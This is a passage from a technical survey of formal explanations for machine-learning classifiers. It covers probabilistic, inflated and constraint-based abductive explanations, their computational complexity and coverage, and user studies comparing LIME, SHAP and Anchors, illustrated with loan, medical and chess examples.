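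In Example T, fixing one feature of (1, 1, 1, 1) preserves the class with probability 5/8. Any higher δ requires at least two features, so the explanation is no shorter than {1, 2} or {3, 4}. It may also be less informative. With δ = 0.75, the set {1, 3} qualifies and neither feature can be removed, but it contains only one feature from each pair, so it doesn't guarantee the class.

### Why removing single features is no longer enough

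The procedure that frees one feature at a time relies on a sufficient set staying sufficient when features are added. Probabilistic explanations lack this property. In Example L, fixing feature 2 in addition to feature 1 lowers the probability from 1/2 to 3/8, because x₂ = 0 is the worst value for class 1.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, show how the procedure can stop at a set that is larger than necessary. Their example has three binary features, and the class is 1 unless exactly two of them are 1. The instance is (1, 1, 1) and δ is 5/8. If any one feature is freed, the class stays 1 with a probability of only 1/2, so the procedure keeps all three features. But if all three are freed, five of the eight inputs are in class 1, so the probability is exactly 5/8 and the empty set would have been enough.

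Izza and colleagues call a set of features locally minimal if removing any single feature drops the probability below the required threshold δ. A set is minimal if no smaller subset of it reaches δ. The example above is locally minimal but not minimal.

Even local minimality may take more than one pass over the features. Suppose the class is 1 when x₃ is 1 and either x₁ is 1 or x₂ is 0, the instance is (1, 1, 1) and δ is 0.6. The procedure first tries to free feature 1, but keeps it because the probability would fall to 1/2, below δ. It then frees feature 2 and keeps feature 3. The result is {1, 3}, but feature 1 can now be freed because fixing feature 3 alone gives a probability of 3/4. The algorithm that Izza and colleagues describe makes only one pass, so it can return a set with a feature that could still be freed.

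Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that locally minimal and minimal sets are the same for linear classifiers with independent features. Fixing a given feature of such a classifier either never lowers the probability or never raises it, whichever other features are fixed. Suppose a locally minimal set S had a smaller subset that reached δ. If fixing one of the features in S but outside the subset never raised the probability, S would still reach δ without that feature, which contradicts local minimality. So fixing any of these features never lowers the probability. Adding all but one of them to the subset would then give a set that reaches δ with one feature fewer than S, which also contradicts local minimality.

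### Trees: easy to check, hard to search

For a decision tree, a program can calculate the probability exactly by counting the inputs that reach each leaf. If only x₁ = 1 is fixed in Example T, eight inputs remain. The four with x₂ = 1 all reach class 1. Of the other four, only the one with x₃ = x₄ = 1 reaches class 1, so the probability of class 1 is 5/8.

Finding a good set is much harder. Arenas and colleagues prove that computing a smallest probabilistic explanation for a tree is NP-hard for every fixed δ above 0. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a minimal one for every δ. The second result is more surprising, because a minimal exact explanation for a tree is easy to compute. But they show that minimal explanations are easy to find in monotonic trees, and that even smallest ones are easy to find when every subtree shares only a few features with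 the rest of the tree.

For trees in general, it doesn't help to settle for a set that is nearly as small as possible. Kozachinskiy considers trees with n features and any small number ε above 0, and proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell two very different cases apart:

- some set of at most n^ε features preserves the prediction with probability 1 − ε or more;
- no set with fewer than n − n^ε features preserves it even with probability ε.

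With n = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, this is the difference between a tree where ten features preserve the prediction 75% of the time and one where no set of fewer than 9,990 features preserves it even 25% of the time. The proof assumes that SAT has no algorithm much faster than those known today.

Kozachinskiy produces the large gap by taking a tree for which it is hard to tell whether fixing some set of features at 1 makes class 1 very likely, and adding a second way to reach class 1 that requires a long list of extra features to be 1. If such a set exists, it also works for the new tree. Otherwise, the explanation has to fix almost all the extra features. Like the other hardness results, this one concerns the worst case.

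### Linear classifiers: close to the smallest

For linear classifiers, unlike for trees, calculating the probability exactly is hard because it means counting inputs, but knowing which sets to consider is easy. Subercaseaux and colleagues use the ease of choosing sets in an algorithm for binary features whose values are all equally likely.

1. Score each feature by how far the sum would fall if the feature changed. (For an instance in class 0, use how far it would rise.) In Example L, the scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1.
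2. Sort the features by score. For each size k, the k features with the highest scores have the highest probability of preserving the class, so no other set of that size needs checking.
3. Choose a target δ* at random between δ − ε and δ + ε, where ε is a small tolerance set by the user.
4. Use binary search to find the smallest k that reaches δ*, and estimate the probability at each step from random inputs.

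Choosing the target at random makes sampling reliable. If the true probability of a candidate set were almost exactly δ, no reasonable number of samples could show which side of δ it was on. A random target is unlikely to fall that close to any of the probabilities the search checks.

The result is very likely to be a smallest explanation for δ*, but not necessarily for δ. Subercaseaux and colleagues argue that a bank customer who asks for an explanation that holds for 95% of applicants won't mind one that holds for 94.9997%. A bank that must guarantee at least 95% can aim slightly higher.

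With δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the randomized algorithm would return {1, 3} for Example L about a quarter of the time and {1, 3, 4} otherwise. In larger models, a small change in the target can change the explanation's length by a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of features.

The running time is polynomial but can still be long. For 500 features, a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1%, the paper's formula requires more than 100 million random inputs at each step of the search. The researchers say this setting requires a lot of computation.

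### How much shorter the explanations become

Izza and colleagues tested probabilistic explanations on decision trees, with up to 500 instances per dataset. They used a solver to find the smallest set of features from the instance's path that reached a given probability, assuming all inputs were equally likely. The table gives the average numbers of features.

| Dataset | Path | Exact | δ = 95% | δ = 90% |
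|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 10.7 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Dermatology | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Chess endgames | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Letters | 11.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Soybean diseases | 7.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Spam | 8.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Texture | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Allowing exceptions in up to 5% of inputs halved the length of explanations for the spam data, but shortened them by less than 10% for four of the seven datasets. For the adult and letter data, replacing the path with an exact explanation removed far more features than replacing the exact explanation with a probabilistic one, and did so without any loss of certainty.

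Computing a smallest set took between 0.35 and 18.3 seconds on average, depending on the dataset and δ. The procedure that frees one feature at a time took at most 0.01 seconds, and its explanations were at most 0.2 features longer on average. At least 96% of these explanations were minimal, so the problems described above were rare.

Anchors did much worse on the same trees. With a target precision of 95% and uniform samples, its rules were longer than the exact explanations for six of the seven datasets. Its rules for spam had 28 features on average, preserved the prediction for only 65% of inputs and took almost 14 minutes each to compute. Fernandes and Rocha report the opposite for linear classifiers, where Anchors gave shorter rules than the exact methods but without the guarantee those methods provide.

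For naive Bayes classifiers, Izza and colleagues round the logarithms and build a table of how many combinations of feature values lead to each possible total. This gives the probability without sampling. Their version of the radio example has five stations, and the classifier labels a listener who likes stations 1 and 5 and dislikes the other three as young. The exact explanation is stations 1, 2 and 5. With δ = 0.85, station 2 can be dropped, because stations 1 and 5 alone preserve the prediction in seven of eight cases. The only exception is a listener who likes all five stations.

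On four of the ten naive Bayes datasets, the exact explanations averaged more than ten features. The researchers then shortened explanations with more than seven features, removing features as long as the probability of preserving the prediction stayed at 95% or more. On mushroom data, this lowered the average from 10.7 to 5.1 features, and the shorter explanations preserved the prediction for 96.5% of inputs on average. Computing an explanation took no more than two seconds on average for any dataset.

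Chess endgames were more difficult. Even with δ = 90%, only 64% of the explanations met the target of seven features or fewer, although the average was 5.4. For the decision graph trained on lending data, the same δ reduced the average only from 8.0 features to 7.2.

### What the probability depends on

An exact explanation depends only on which inputs are possible, while a probabilistic one also depends on how common they are, and real data rarely follow a uniform distribution.

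In the example with 1,000 features, suppose that each of the last 999 features is 1 in only 20% of inputs, independently of the others. On average, about 200 of them are then 1, and feature 1 alone preserves the class in fewer than one case in 10,000. If each is 1 in 25% of inputs, feature 1 alone preserves the class about half the time. Correlation can also make it preserve the class less often. If the last 999 features are always equal to each other, and are all 1 in half of the inputs, the class changes in the other half.

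The same can happen in Example L. The set {1, 3} fails only when x₂ = 0, x₄ = 0 and x₅ = 1. If each of these values occurs in 90% of inputs, independently, {1, 3} preserves the class with probability 27% instead of 87.5%.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* defines probabilistic explanations for any distribution, not just the uniform one, but they are harder to compute when the distribution isn't uniform. The sorting argument for linear classifiers no longer works when some features are 1 more often than others, because fixing a feature that almost always has the instance's value anyway makes little difference, even if its weight is large. Subercaseaux and colleagues leave open whether another fast algorithm exists for this case.

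SHAP needs the same kind of assumption. If SHAP explains an output that is 1 when the predicted class matches the instance's and 0 otherwise, the value of a set S in its game is exactly the probability defined above, provided both use the same distribution. Both can use real data instead of a uniform distribution. Anyone can test the claim "These two features preserve the decision for 95% of applicants" by counting outcomes among new applicants, but they can't test a SHAP score this way.

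A probability below 1 means that counterexamples exist, whatever the distribution. Izza and colleagues criticise LIME, SHAP and Anchors because their explanations can fit both an approved and a rejected loan application, and argue that such explanations give no insight into the rejection. By that standard, their own probabilistic explanations also fail. Their advantage is that the program calculates the share of exceptions exactly for the assumed distribution, instead of estimating it.

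Koriche and colleagues let the user choose how much weight to give inputs near the instance. In their distribution, the probability of an input falls by a factor of e^σ for each feature that differs from the instance, and σ = 0 gives the uniform distribution. With σ = 2, each free feature has about a 12% probability of changing, and {1, 3} preserves the class in Example L with 91% probability.

Their explanations also contain weights. In one example, a customer's interest rate of 8% is the sum of −3 points for a low debt ratio and +11 points for a short credit history. An explanation can use at most k features, and their contributions must add up to the model's actual output. The algorithm fits the weights to the model's outputs on random inputs. The researchers prove that the explanation's error, averaged over inputs with the same weighted total, is at most (1 + e^−σ)^k times the error of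 this fit. With seven features, the factor is 128 for a uniform distribution and about 2.4 for σ = 2, so the bound is only useful close to the instance. In their tests, these explanations had a lower error than LIME's.

### Choosing between exact, probabilistic and simpler

The smallest exact explanation is the best starting point when it can be computed quickly, as it can for linear classifiers. For a decision tree, one can start with a minimal explanation instead. If the result has few features, there is no reason to use an explanation that allows exceptions.

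A longer exact explanation is still worth having when exceptions matter, as in a legal dispute, a safety check or a setting where people may search for loopholes. For a linear classifier, a program can make the explanation easier to read by listing its features in order of importance, with the probability reached after each one. For Example L, the list would be feature 1 (50%), feature 3 (87.5%) and feature 4 (100%), and readers could stop where they liked.

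A probabilistic explanation makes sense when it is much shorter than the exact one, the distribution is realistic, and an occasional exception does little harm. The user should see the probability, the distribution and, if possible, a counterexample. For example, "Feature 1 decides this, except when fewer than 250 of the other features are 1" is more informative than the list of 251 features or the probability 0.999999.

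If the explanations stay long even with a δ of 90%, as for many of the chess predictions, the classifier probably relies on many features at once. Training a simpler model may then be better. A tree that tests at most seven features on any path never needs more than seven features in an explanation, and neither does a linear classifier with seven nonzero weights. The new model may be less accurate, which its developers can measure before they switch. Its explanations also don't apply to decisions that the old model has already made.

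## When an abductive explanation covers too few cases

Suppose a bank explains a rejection with "age = 25 and income = 31,400". If this is an abductive explanation, the classifier rejects everyone with exactly that age and income. The rule is true, but it applies to almost nobody, and a 26-year-old learns nothing from it. Critics also object that one prediction may have thousands of abductive explanations, so an applicant who sees only one doesn't know what the others contain. They add that each explanation must hold even for impossible inputs, such as an unmarried husband, so it may include conditions that no real case needs.

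The coverage of an explanation is the share of possible or real inputs to which its rule applies. If all features are binary, each condition halves the number of possible inputs that fit, so a rule's coverage of possible inputs depends only on its length. The explanation {1, 2} in Example T covers a quarter of all possible inputs, and {1, 3, 4} in Example L covers an eighth.

With numeric features, even a short rule can cover very few cases. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) point out that giving a patient's height as 1.825 m is less informative than giving a range from 1.75 m to 1.84 m. Measurement error makes this worse. *Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples* gives the example of an explanation that fixes a patient's blood pressure at 140.0 and may no longer hold for a reading of 140.1.

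### From exact values to ranges

A hypothetical decision tree for loans uses only income, from 0 to 99 thousand, and age, from 20 to 79. With income in whole thousands and age in whole years, there are 6,000 possible applicants. The tree tests income first and then, if necessary, age.

| Income (thousands) | Decision |
|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | Reject |
| 30 to 49 | Approve from age 40 |
| 50 to 99 | Approve from age 30 |

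The tree approves a 45-year-old with an income of 40. Neither value alone guarantees approval, so the abductive explanation contains both features. The next table shows three ways to state that explanation.

| Rule | Applicants covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values: age 45, income 40 | 1 | 0.02% |
| Path conditions: age 40 or over, income 30 to 49 | 800 | 13.3% |
| Widened ranges: age 40 or over, income 30 or over | 2,800 | 46.7% |

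The path conditions require no extra computation, because the tree already contains them. But they include an upper income limit of 49 only because higher incomes follow another branch. A 45-year-old with an income of 60 also gets a loan.

An inflated explanation removes such limits. It is an abductive explanation S with a set of allowed values Eᵢ for each feature in S, which includes the instance's own value:

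> for every input x: if xᵢ is in Eᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

The sets must also be so large that adding values to any one of them would break the guarantee. Izza and colleagues compute them by starting from the exact values and widening one feature at a time. In the loan example, the program first keeps age at 45 and finds that any income from 30 to 99 leads to approval. It then keeps this income range and finds that any age from 40 to 79 also leads to approval. The tree approves 3,300 of the 6,000 possible applicants, and the resulting rule covers 85% of those approved.

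For a categorical feature, the program tries adding each of the other values and keeps those that preserve the guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier predicts accident risk from a driver's age group and the colour of the car. For a young adult with a red car, the exact explanation covers one of 18 combinations. Widening it gives "young adult or senior, with a red, blue, green or black car", which covers all eight combinations that the model classifies as risky.

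For a numeric feature, the program moves the limit in small steps until the guarantee fails, or finds that point by binary search. For trees and tree ensembles, it can instead treat each interval between neighbouring thresholds as a category.

The step size matters for other classifiers. In another of the paper's examples, a student's final score is the larger of two numbers: the project mark, and a weighted average of 30% quiz, 60% exam and 10% homework. All marks run from 0 to 10, and a score from 7 to just under 9 earns a B. A student with 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and 8 for the project gets a B, and the quiz and project marks alone guarantee it. With steps of 0.2, the program widens these to a quiz mark of up to 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8. With steps of 1, the upper limits would be 6 for the quiz and 8 for the project, and the rule would cover 6% of all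 mark combinations, compared with 13% for the exact limits. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) avoids this problem by using an optimiser to find each limit directly.

Ranges also make contrastive explanations more useful. Suppose a classifier predicts a high risk of disease for anyone aged 60 or over who weighs 80 kg or more. For a 65-year-old who weighs 85 kg, weight alone is a contrastive explanation, and the range "below 80 kg" specifies which weights would change the prediction.

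Izza and colleagues tested their method on 100-tree random forests for 38 datasets. The method widened explanations for all but three datasets. For half the datasets, it added more than 100 values or intervals on average. These counts don't show how much coverage increased, because a forest can divide one feature into hundreds of very narrow intervals.

The paper describes the extra computation time as modest, which is true for most of the datasets. The average time was under 0.5 seconds for half of them, but 144 seconds for one breast cancer dataset, compared with 0.8 seconds for an explanation with exact values.

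### The most general explanation

The result of widening can depend on the order in which features are widened. For a 45-year-old with an income of 60 in the loan example, widening income first gives the same rule as before, which covers 46.7% of possible applicants. Widening age first gives "age 30 or over, income 50 or over", which covers 41.7%. Neither rule can be widened further, so both are inflated explanations.

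The difference can be larger for a linear classifier. Suppose it approves anyone whose two scores, each between 0 and 10, add up to at least 10, and an applicant has 8 on both. A program that lowers the minimum for the first score as far as possible produces the rule "first score at least 2, second at least 8". The second minimum then can't be lowered, and the rule covers 16% of the possible inputs. Setting both minimums at 5 covers 25%, the most that any such rule can.

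Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, search for the inflated explanation with the largest coverage. They argue that people usually get only one explanation, so it should be the one that applies most broadly. Their method resembles the search for a smallest abductive explanation. A solver proposes the largest ranges consistent with the counterexamples found so far, and a second check looks for a new counterexample inside those ranges. If there is none, the ranges give the most general explanation. According to *Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples*, finding the most general explanation takes much more computation than finding an arbitrary inflated one.

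The percentages above count every combination of values equally, so the rule with the highest percentage may not cover the most applicants. If most of the bank's applicants were in their thirties with incomes above 50, the rule with 41.7% coverage would apply to more of them than the rule with 46.7%. The bank can check by counting how many past applicants meet each rule.

### Explanations for groups of similar cases

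*Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples* describes a method in which the user first chooses how far each feature may vary, for instance by 5% of its full range in either direction. The program then looks for a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction within those limits. In tests on small neural networks, this took 1.1 to 1.7 seconds on average, while inflated explanations took 4.6 to 35 seconds. At best, the chosen ranges covered 20% to 50% of the volume covered by inflated explanations, depending on the dataset.

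If the ranges are too wide, no set of features can guarantee the prediction. For some datasets, fewer than half of the instances had an explanation when each feature could vary by 3%. Wider ranges can also make the explanation longer. Suppose a prediction requires x₁ + 0.1x₂ to be at least 8, both features run from 0 to 10, and the instance is (8, 5). With exact values, x₁ alone is enough. If both values may vary by 0.3, x₁ can fall to 7.7, and the explanation needs x₂ as well. The paper's claim that the features in such an explanation always form an ordinary abductive explanation is therefore wrong. The features are sufficient, but one of them may be unnecessary with exact values.

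To explain a group of cases with the same prediction, the program averages them and explains the average, allowing wider ranges for features on which the members differ more. The researchers compared the group method's feature rankings with rankings based on all the abductive explanations of each member. On glass data, the group method's correlation with those rankings was 0.71 to 0.75, compared with 0.36 for SHAP and 0.16 for LIME. On synthetic data, it was 0.64 to 0.67, hardly better than SHAP's 0.63. This comparison favours the group method because it also ranks features by counting abductive explanations.

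A more serious weakness is that the group explanations in these experiments were not valid for every member, because the members differed by more than the ranges allowed. They guarantee the prediction for inputs close to the group's average, which may not resemble any actual patient or applicant.

*On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests*, by Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, keeps the guarantee that an explanation is correct for every input. It also requires the explanation to cover enough of the reference cases that the recipient supplies. In the loan example, someone could name a 70-year-old with an income of 90 as a reference case for the 45-year-old with an income of 40, and the widened rule covers both. The coverage requirement moves the problem one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy.

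### Choosing one explanation out of many

Even a rule with wide coverage may be only one of many explanations. Biradar, Izza and colleagues, in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, consider a model that approves a loan if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the applicant is over 20 and needs the money for education;
- the credit score is above 700;
- the bank balance is above 50,000.

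An applicant who meets all of these conditions has three abductive explanations: age and purpose together, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. If the bank gives only the first, the applicant can't tell whether the credit score played any part.

The bank could show a smallest explanation, which is the easiest to read. Here there are two, so it still has to choose. For binary features, a smallest explanation also has the highest coverage, but this isn't always true for other features. For example, "balance above 50,000" is a single condition but may apply to fewer people than "over 20 and borrowing for education".

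Showing all the explanations works for this applicant, but not for a naive Bayes classifier that averages more than 29,000 explanations per prediction. Sometimes a short description covers the whole list. The linear classifier with 1,000 features has more than 10²⁴⁰ explanations, and each consists of feature 1 and any 250 of the others.

*On Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees and Random Forests* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2022) proposes another option, choosing among abductive explanations by preference. For instance, an applicant may prefer features that are easy to verify. A simple way to apply such a preference is to run the procedure that frees one feature at a time, starting with the least preferred feature. That feature stays in the explanation only if every abductive explanation contains it.

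The bank could also list only the necessary features, which appear in every explanation. They are easy to find for linear classifiers and trees, because they are the features that can each change the prediction alone. This list doesn't depend on anyone's choice, but it may be empty, as it is for the loan applicant. Even when it isn't, its features may not be enough to guarantee the prediction. Biradar and colleagues instead turn the full list of explanations into a score for each feature.

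In most cases, a reasonable compromise is to give one complete explanation, mark the features that every other explanation also contains, and mention that alternatives exist.

The choice also matters because the bank and the applicant may want different things. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) describes how a model's owner can give truthful explanations while revealing as little of the model as possible. The program picks a limited number of the conditions that a case meets, so that together they fit as few other cases as possible. Finding the best selection is NP-hard, but a greedy method excludes at least 63% as many cases as the best selection would. One version adds random conditions if the explanation is shorter than the limit. Requiring explanations to be minimal would prevent this padding, but the owner could still choose the narrowest of several minimal ones.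 Requiring the most general explanation would remove that choice unless several explanations tied.

### Combinations that cannot occur

If some combinations of values are impossible, the guarantee doesn't need to cover them. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints*, by Cooper and Amgoud, discusses a definition that requires a set S to be sufficient only for inputs that satisfy a list of constraints C:

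> for every input x that satisfies C: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

If feature 4 in Example L records having a bank account and feature 5 records having an overdraft, then x₅ can be 1 only if x₄ is 1. This rules out (1, 0, 0, 0, 1), the only counterexample to {1, 3}, so {1, 3} guarantees the class and the explanation no longer needs feature 4. Of the 24 inputs that remain possible, {1, 3, 4} covers four and {1, 3} covers six, so coverage rises from 17% to 25%.

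A shorter rule doesn't always cover more cases. If the constraint were instead that x₄ is always 1 when x₁ is 1, {1, 3} would also be sufficient, but everyone who met it would have x₄ = 1 anyway. The rule would be easier to read, but it would apply to the same inputs.

In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) used a program to extract such dependencies by searching for rules with no exceptions in the training data, such as "if the relationship is 'husband', then the status is 'married'". They then compared the average size of the smallest explanations with and without these rules.

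| Dataset | Abductive, decision lists | Abductive, boosted trees | Contrastive, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 7.5 → 3.7 | 5.0 → 2.8 | 1.1 → 2.1 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 5.7 → 3.7 | 3.9 → 3.1 | 1.1 → 1.2 |
| Lending | 5.3 → 4.3 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 1.0 → 2.0 |
| Recidivism | 9.5 → 5.6 | 6.0 → 4.0 | 1.2 → 1.7 |

Abductive explanations became shorter in every case, and for some predictions they shrank from 14 features to 2. Contrastive explanations became longer because some changes to a single feature are impossible. For example, a husband can't become unmarried and remain a husband, so a realistic contrastive explanation has to change both features.

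With a solver, the extra computation was small. The average time per abductive explanation rose from 80 to 82 milliseconds for boosted trees and fell from 196 to 152 milliseconds for neural networks. Extracting the rules took at most 30 seconds for 59 of the 62 dataset versions and less than 50 minutes for the other three.

With constraints, however, the fast algorithms for linear classifiers and single trees can stop working. In Example L, feature 4 can no longer take its worst value while x₅ stays at 1, so we can't just add the two features' drops. Finding the lowest possible sum can be NP-hard even if each constraint links only two features. For a tree, the program can still go through the leaves, but it must check for each leaf whether any possible input reaches it. This check is fast for constraints of the form "if a, then b", but as hard as SAT for arbitrary constraints.

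Constraints can also produce explanations made up of features the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier predicts class 1 whenever x₁ = 0 and never uses x₂, and x₂ is always 1 when x₁ is 1. Then x₂ = 0 implies x₁ = 0, so {2} is an abductive explanation for (0, 0). SHAP with conditioning has the same problem. There can be many such explanations. If x₂₁ is 1 exactly when at least ten of 20 other features are 1, a classifier that outputs x₂₁ has 184,757 explanations for the input with all 1s, and only one of them, {21}, contains the feature the classifier uses.

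Cooper and Amgoud discard an explanation if another one covers all the same possible inputs and more. In the example with two features, x₁ = 0 covers (0, 0) and (0, 1), while x₂ = 0 covers only (0, 0), so they keep {1} and discard {2}. With 21 features, only {21} remains. But they prove that testing whether an explanation passes this comparison is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which is again one level above NP.

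### When a learned dependency is false

A constraint that follows from the meaning of the features, such as "husbands are married", is safe, but one learned from a pattern in the data may not be. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* includes a table of six inputs for the function in Example T. Both inputs with x₁ = 1 also have x₂ = 1, so a program could learn the rule "if x₁ = 1, then x₂ = 1". This rule would shorten the explanation {1, 2} to {1}. But if someone with the values (1, 0, 0, 0) applies later, the classifier predicts class 0, so the shorter explanation does not guarantee the original prediction.

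Relying on a limited sample can also produce explanations that contradict each other. Suppose no animal in the data both feeds its young milk and lays eggs. "Feeds its young milk" could then explain why a mouse is a mammal, and "lays eggs" why an eagle isn't. A platypus does both, so one explanation implies that it is a mammal and the other that it isn't. Explanations for different classes can't overlap this way if they hold for every possible input.

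Yu and colleagues tested their rules on data not used to learn them, and the rules held for about 99% of the cases on average. But the program found about 2,100 rules per dataset. If a dataset had 2,000 rules and each failed for 1% of new cases, a new case would break 20 of them on average. Most explanations use few of the rules, so the risk that any one explanation relies on a broken rule is much smaller.

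To make this risk visible, their program also reports which rules an explanation depends on. It tries removing each rule in turn and keeps a rule only if the guarantee fails without it. Someone who knows the subject can then reject an explanation that relies on a doubtful rule. *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations* (Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, 2025) uses rules from data to shorten the explanations of trees and forests and to improve the models' predictions.

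### Where LIME and SHAP scores apply

Constraints also allow a fairer test of LIME, SHAP and Anchors, because a counterexample that can't exist no longer counts against them. Yu and colleagues turned LIME and SHAP scores into sets of features by taking every feature whose score supported the prediction. They then checked how often each tool's set was sufficient, with and without the learned rules.

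| Tool | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchors | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

Many of the earlier failures therefore involved combinations of feature values that, judging by the data, appear never to occur. SHAP's figures are high partly because its sets contain many features, and most of the correct sets included features that weren't necessary for the guarantee.

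Such a set can serve as a rule, but the scores don't come with a region in which they hold. In the loan example, the rule "age 40 or over, income 30 or over" covers a 45-year-old with an income of 40 and another with an income of 60. If all 6,000 applicants are equally likely and SHAP explains an output of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, age scores 0.24 and income 0.21 for the first applicant. For the second, age scores 0.16 and income 0.29. The scores correctly show that the higher income contributes more, which the rule doesn't show. But a reader can't tell from the first applicant's scores that they stay the same up to an income of 49 and change at 50.

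LIME's sample weights fall gradually with distance from the explained case, so they don't define which other cases the explanation covers. A user who wants to know whether the feature scores also apply to a similar applicant has to run LIME or SHAP again. An Anchors rule specifies the cases it applies to, though the classifier may give some of them a different class from the one the rule predicts.

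## What studies with users show

People can like an explanation without learning anything from it, so a test of usefulness has to measure what they can do with it. Researchers mostly ask participants to predict the model's output on new inputs, spot its errors, or make their own decision with the model's help, such as whether to approve a loan.

An explanation can help with one task and harm another. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which feature importance scores helped people predict a model's behaviour but made them worse at detecting its mistakes. Users' ratings of an explanation method can also be a poor guide to how well they perform with it. *LIMEtree* (2020) reports a pilot study that compared LIME with small decision trees fitted to a black-box model. All the participants found LIME easy or very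 easy to use, but they did worse with it than with the trees.

In a user test for the original SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit for simple outputs, such as a sickness score that was higher when a patient had only one of two symptoms. The answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. This shows that SHAP divides credit in a way people find natural, but not that its scores help anyone predict or correct a model.

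A search found no experiments that compare abductive explanations with LIME or SHAP scores, though one may exist. There is therefore only indirect evidence on whether formal explanations are too long or too narrow for people. The closest studies use Anchors rules, which look like abductive explanations but allow exceptions.

### Anchors rules beside LIME and SHAP

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a neural network's output. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with movie reviews and others with the Adult income data.

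In one task, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other, they saw an input and the model's prediction, then predicted the model's output after some of the input's values changed. They did this with and without an explanation of the original prediction. Half the model's predictions in the test were wrong, so participants couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer.

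| Data | Explanation | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% margin | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | LIME | +11.3 | ±8.8 | 5.4 |
| Incomes | Anchors | +5.0 | ±8.6 | 5.0 |
| Reviews | LIME | +1.0 | ±9.6 | 4.8 |
| Reviews | Anchors | +1.7 | ±9.4 | 3.9 |

Only LIME on the income data made a clear difference to accuracy, which started at about 71%. This doesn't show that LIME is better than Anchors, because the gap between them on that data is about six points, no larger than its standard error, and each combination of method and data had only about four participants.

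The ratings didn't predict who would answer correctly. On the income data, a rating one point higher was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points.

An Anchors rule, like an abductive explanation, gives no information about the prediction once one of its conditions fails. For one of the movie reviews, the model rated a sentence beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and the Anchors rule consisted of the single word "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict the output for a version that replaced this word with "teary", to which the rule no longer applied. A contrastive explanation at least identifies changes that can flip the prediction.

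How a user test treats inputs that a rule doesn't cover can determine which explanation method scores best. Hase and Bansal required an answer for every input, and they point out that the user test in the 2018 Anchors paper did not. A narrow rule can score very well if participants can skip the inputs it doesn't cover. When they must answer every time, they have to guess on most inputs, so the rule scores poorly even though it's correct wherever it applies.

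Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared Anchors with SHAP in a larger study that measured decisions. They divided 288 people into six groups and asked each person to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group had no AI assistance, while the other five saw a random forest's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy. One of these five groups got no explanation. The other four each got a different type, which was either SHAP scores, an Anchors rule, three similar applications, or three counterfactuals (altered versions of the application that would get the other decision). Participants earned a bonus for each correct decision. The model was wrong on three of the eight applications, so anyone who always followed it would miss three bonuses.

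No explanation produced a significant gain in accuracy at the study's threshold of p < 0.01. SHAP (p = 0.035) and counterfactuals (p = 0.015) would have passed the usual threshold of 0.05, but Anchors would not. Twelve participants called the rules useful and easy to understand, while twelve complained that they were hard to follow or lacked reasoning.

Participants found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP scores. Yet in a further analysis, the counterfactuals improved accuracy, and the coefficients suggest that almost all of the gain came from applications the model got wrong. Cau and Spano planned this analysis only after the main tests, so it needs repeating.

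Participants had to match the true outcome of each loan. This is a hard test for any formal explanation, because an abductive explanation only guarantees what the model will predict. When the prediction is wrong, a correct explanation of it can help only if the reader notices that the listed features are a bad reason for the decision.

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), people answered a different kind of question, about how changing a feature would affect the model's output. With 20 people per group and 15 test cases each, accuracy was 69% with LIME and 41% with SHAP. People given SHAP scores or no explanation generally did no better than random guessing.

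Example L shows why SHAP can fail here. Feature 3 has a score of +1.5, but raising the feature from 0 to 1 lowers the sum by 3. The score is positive because the instance's value of 0 adds more to the sum than the average value does. The abductive explanation {1, 3, 4} doesn't give the direction of the effect either. The contrastive explanation {3} does answer the question, because a binary feature can only change to its other value.

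### Whether shorter explanations work better

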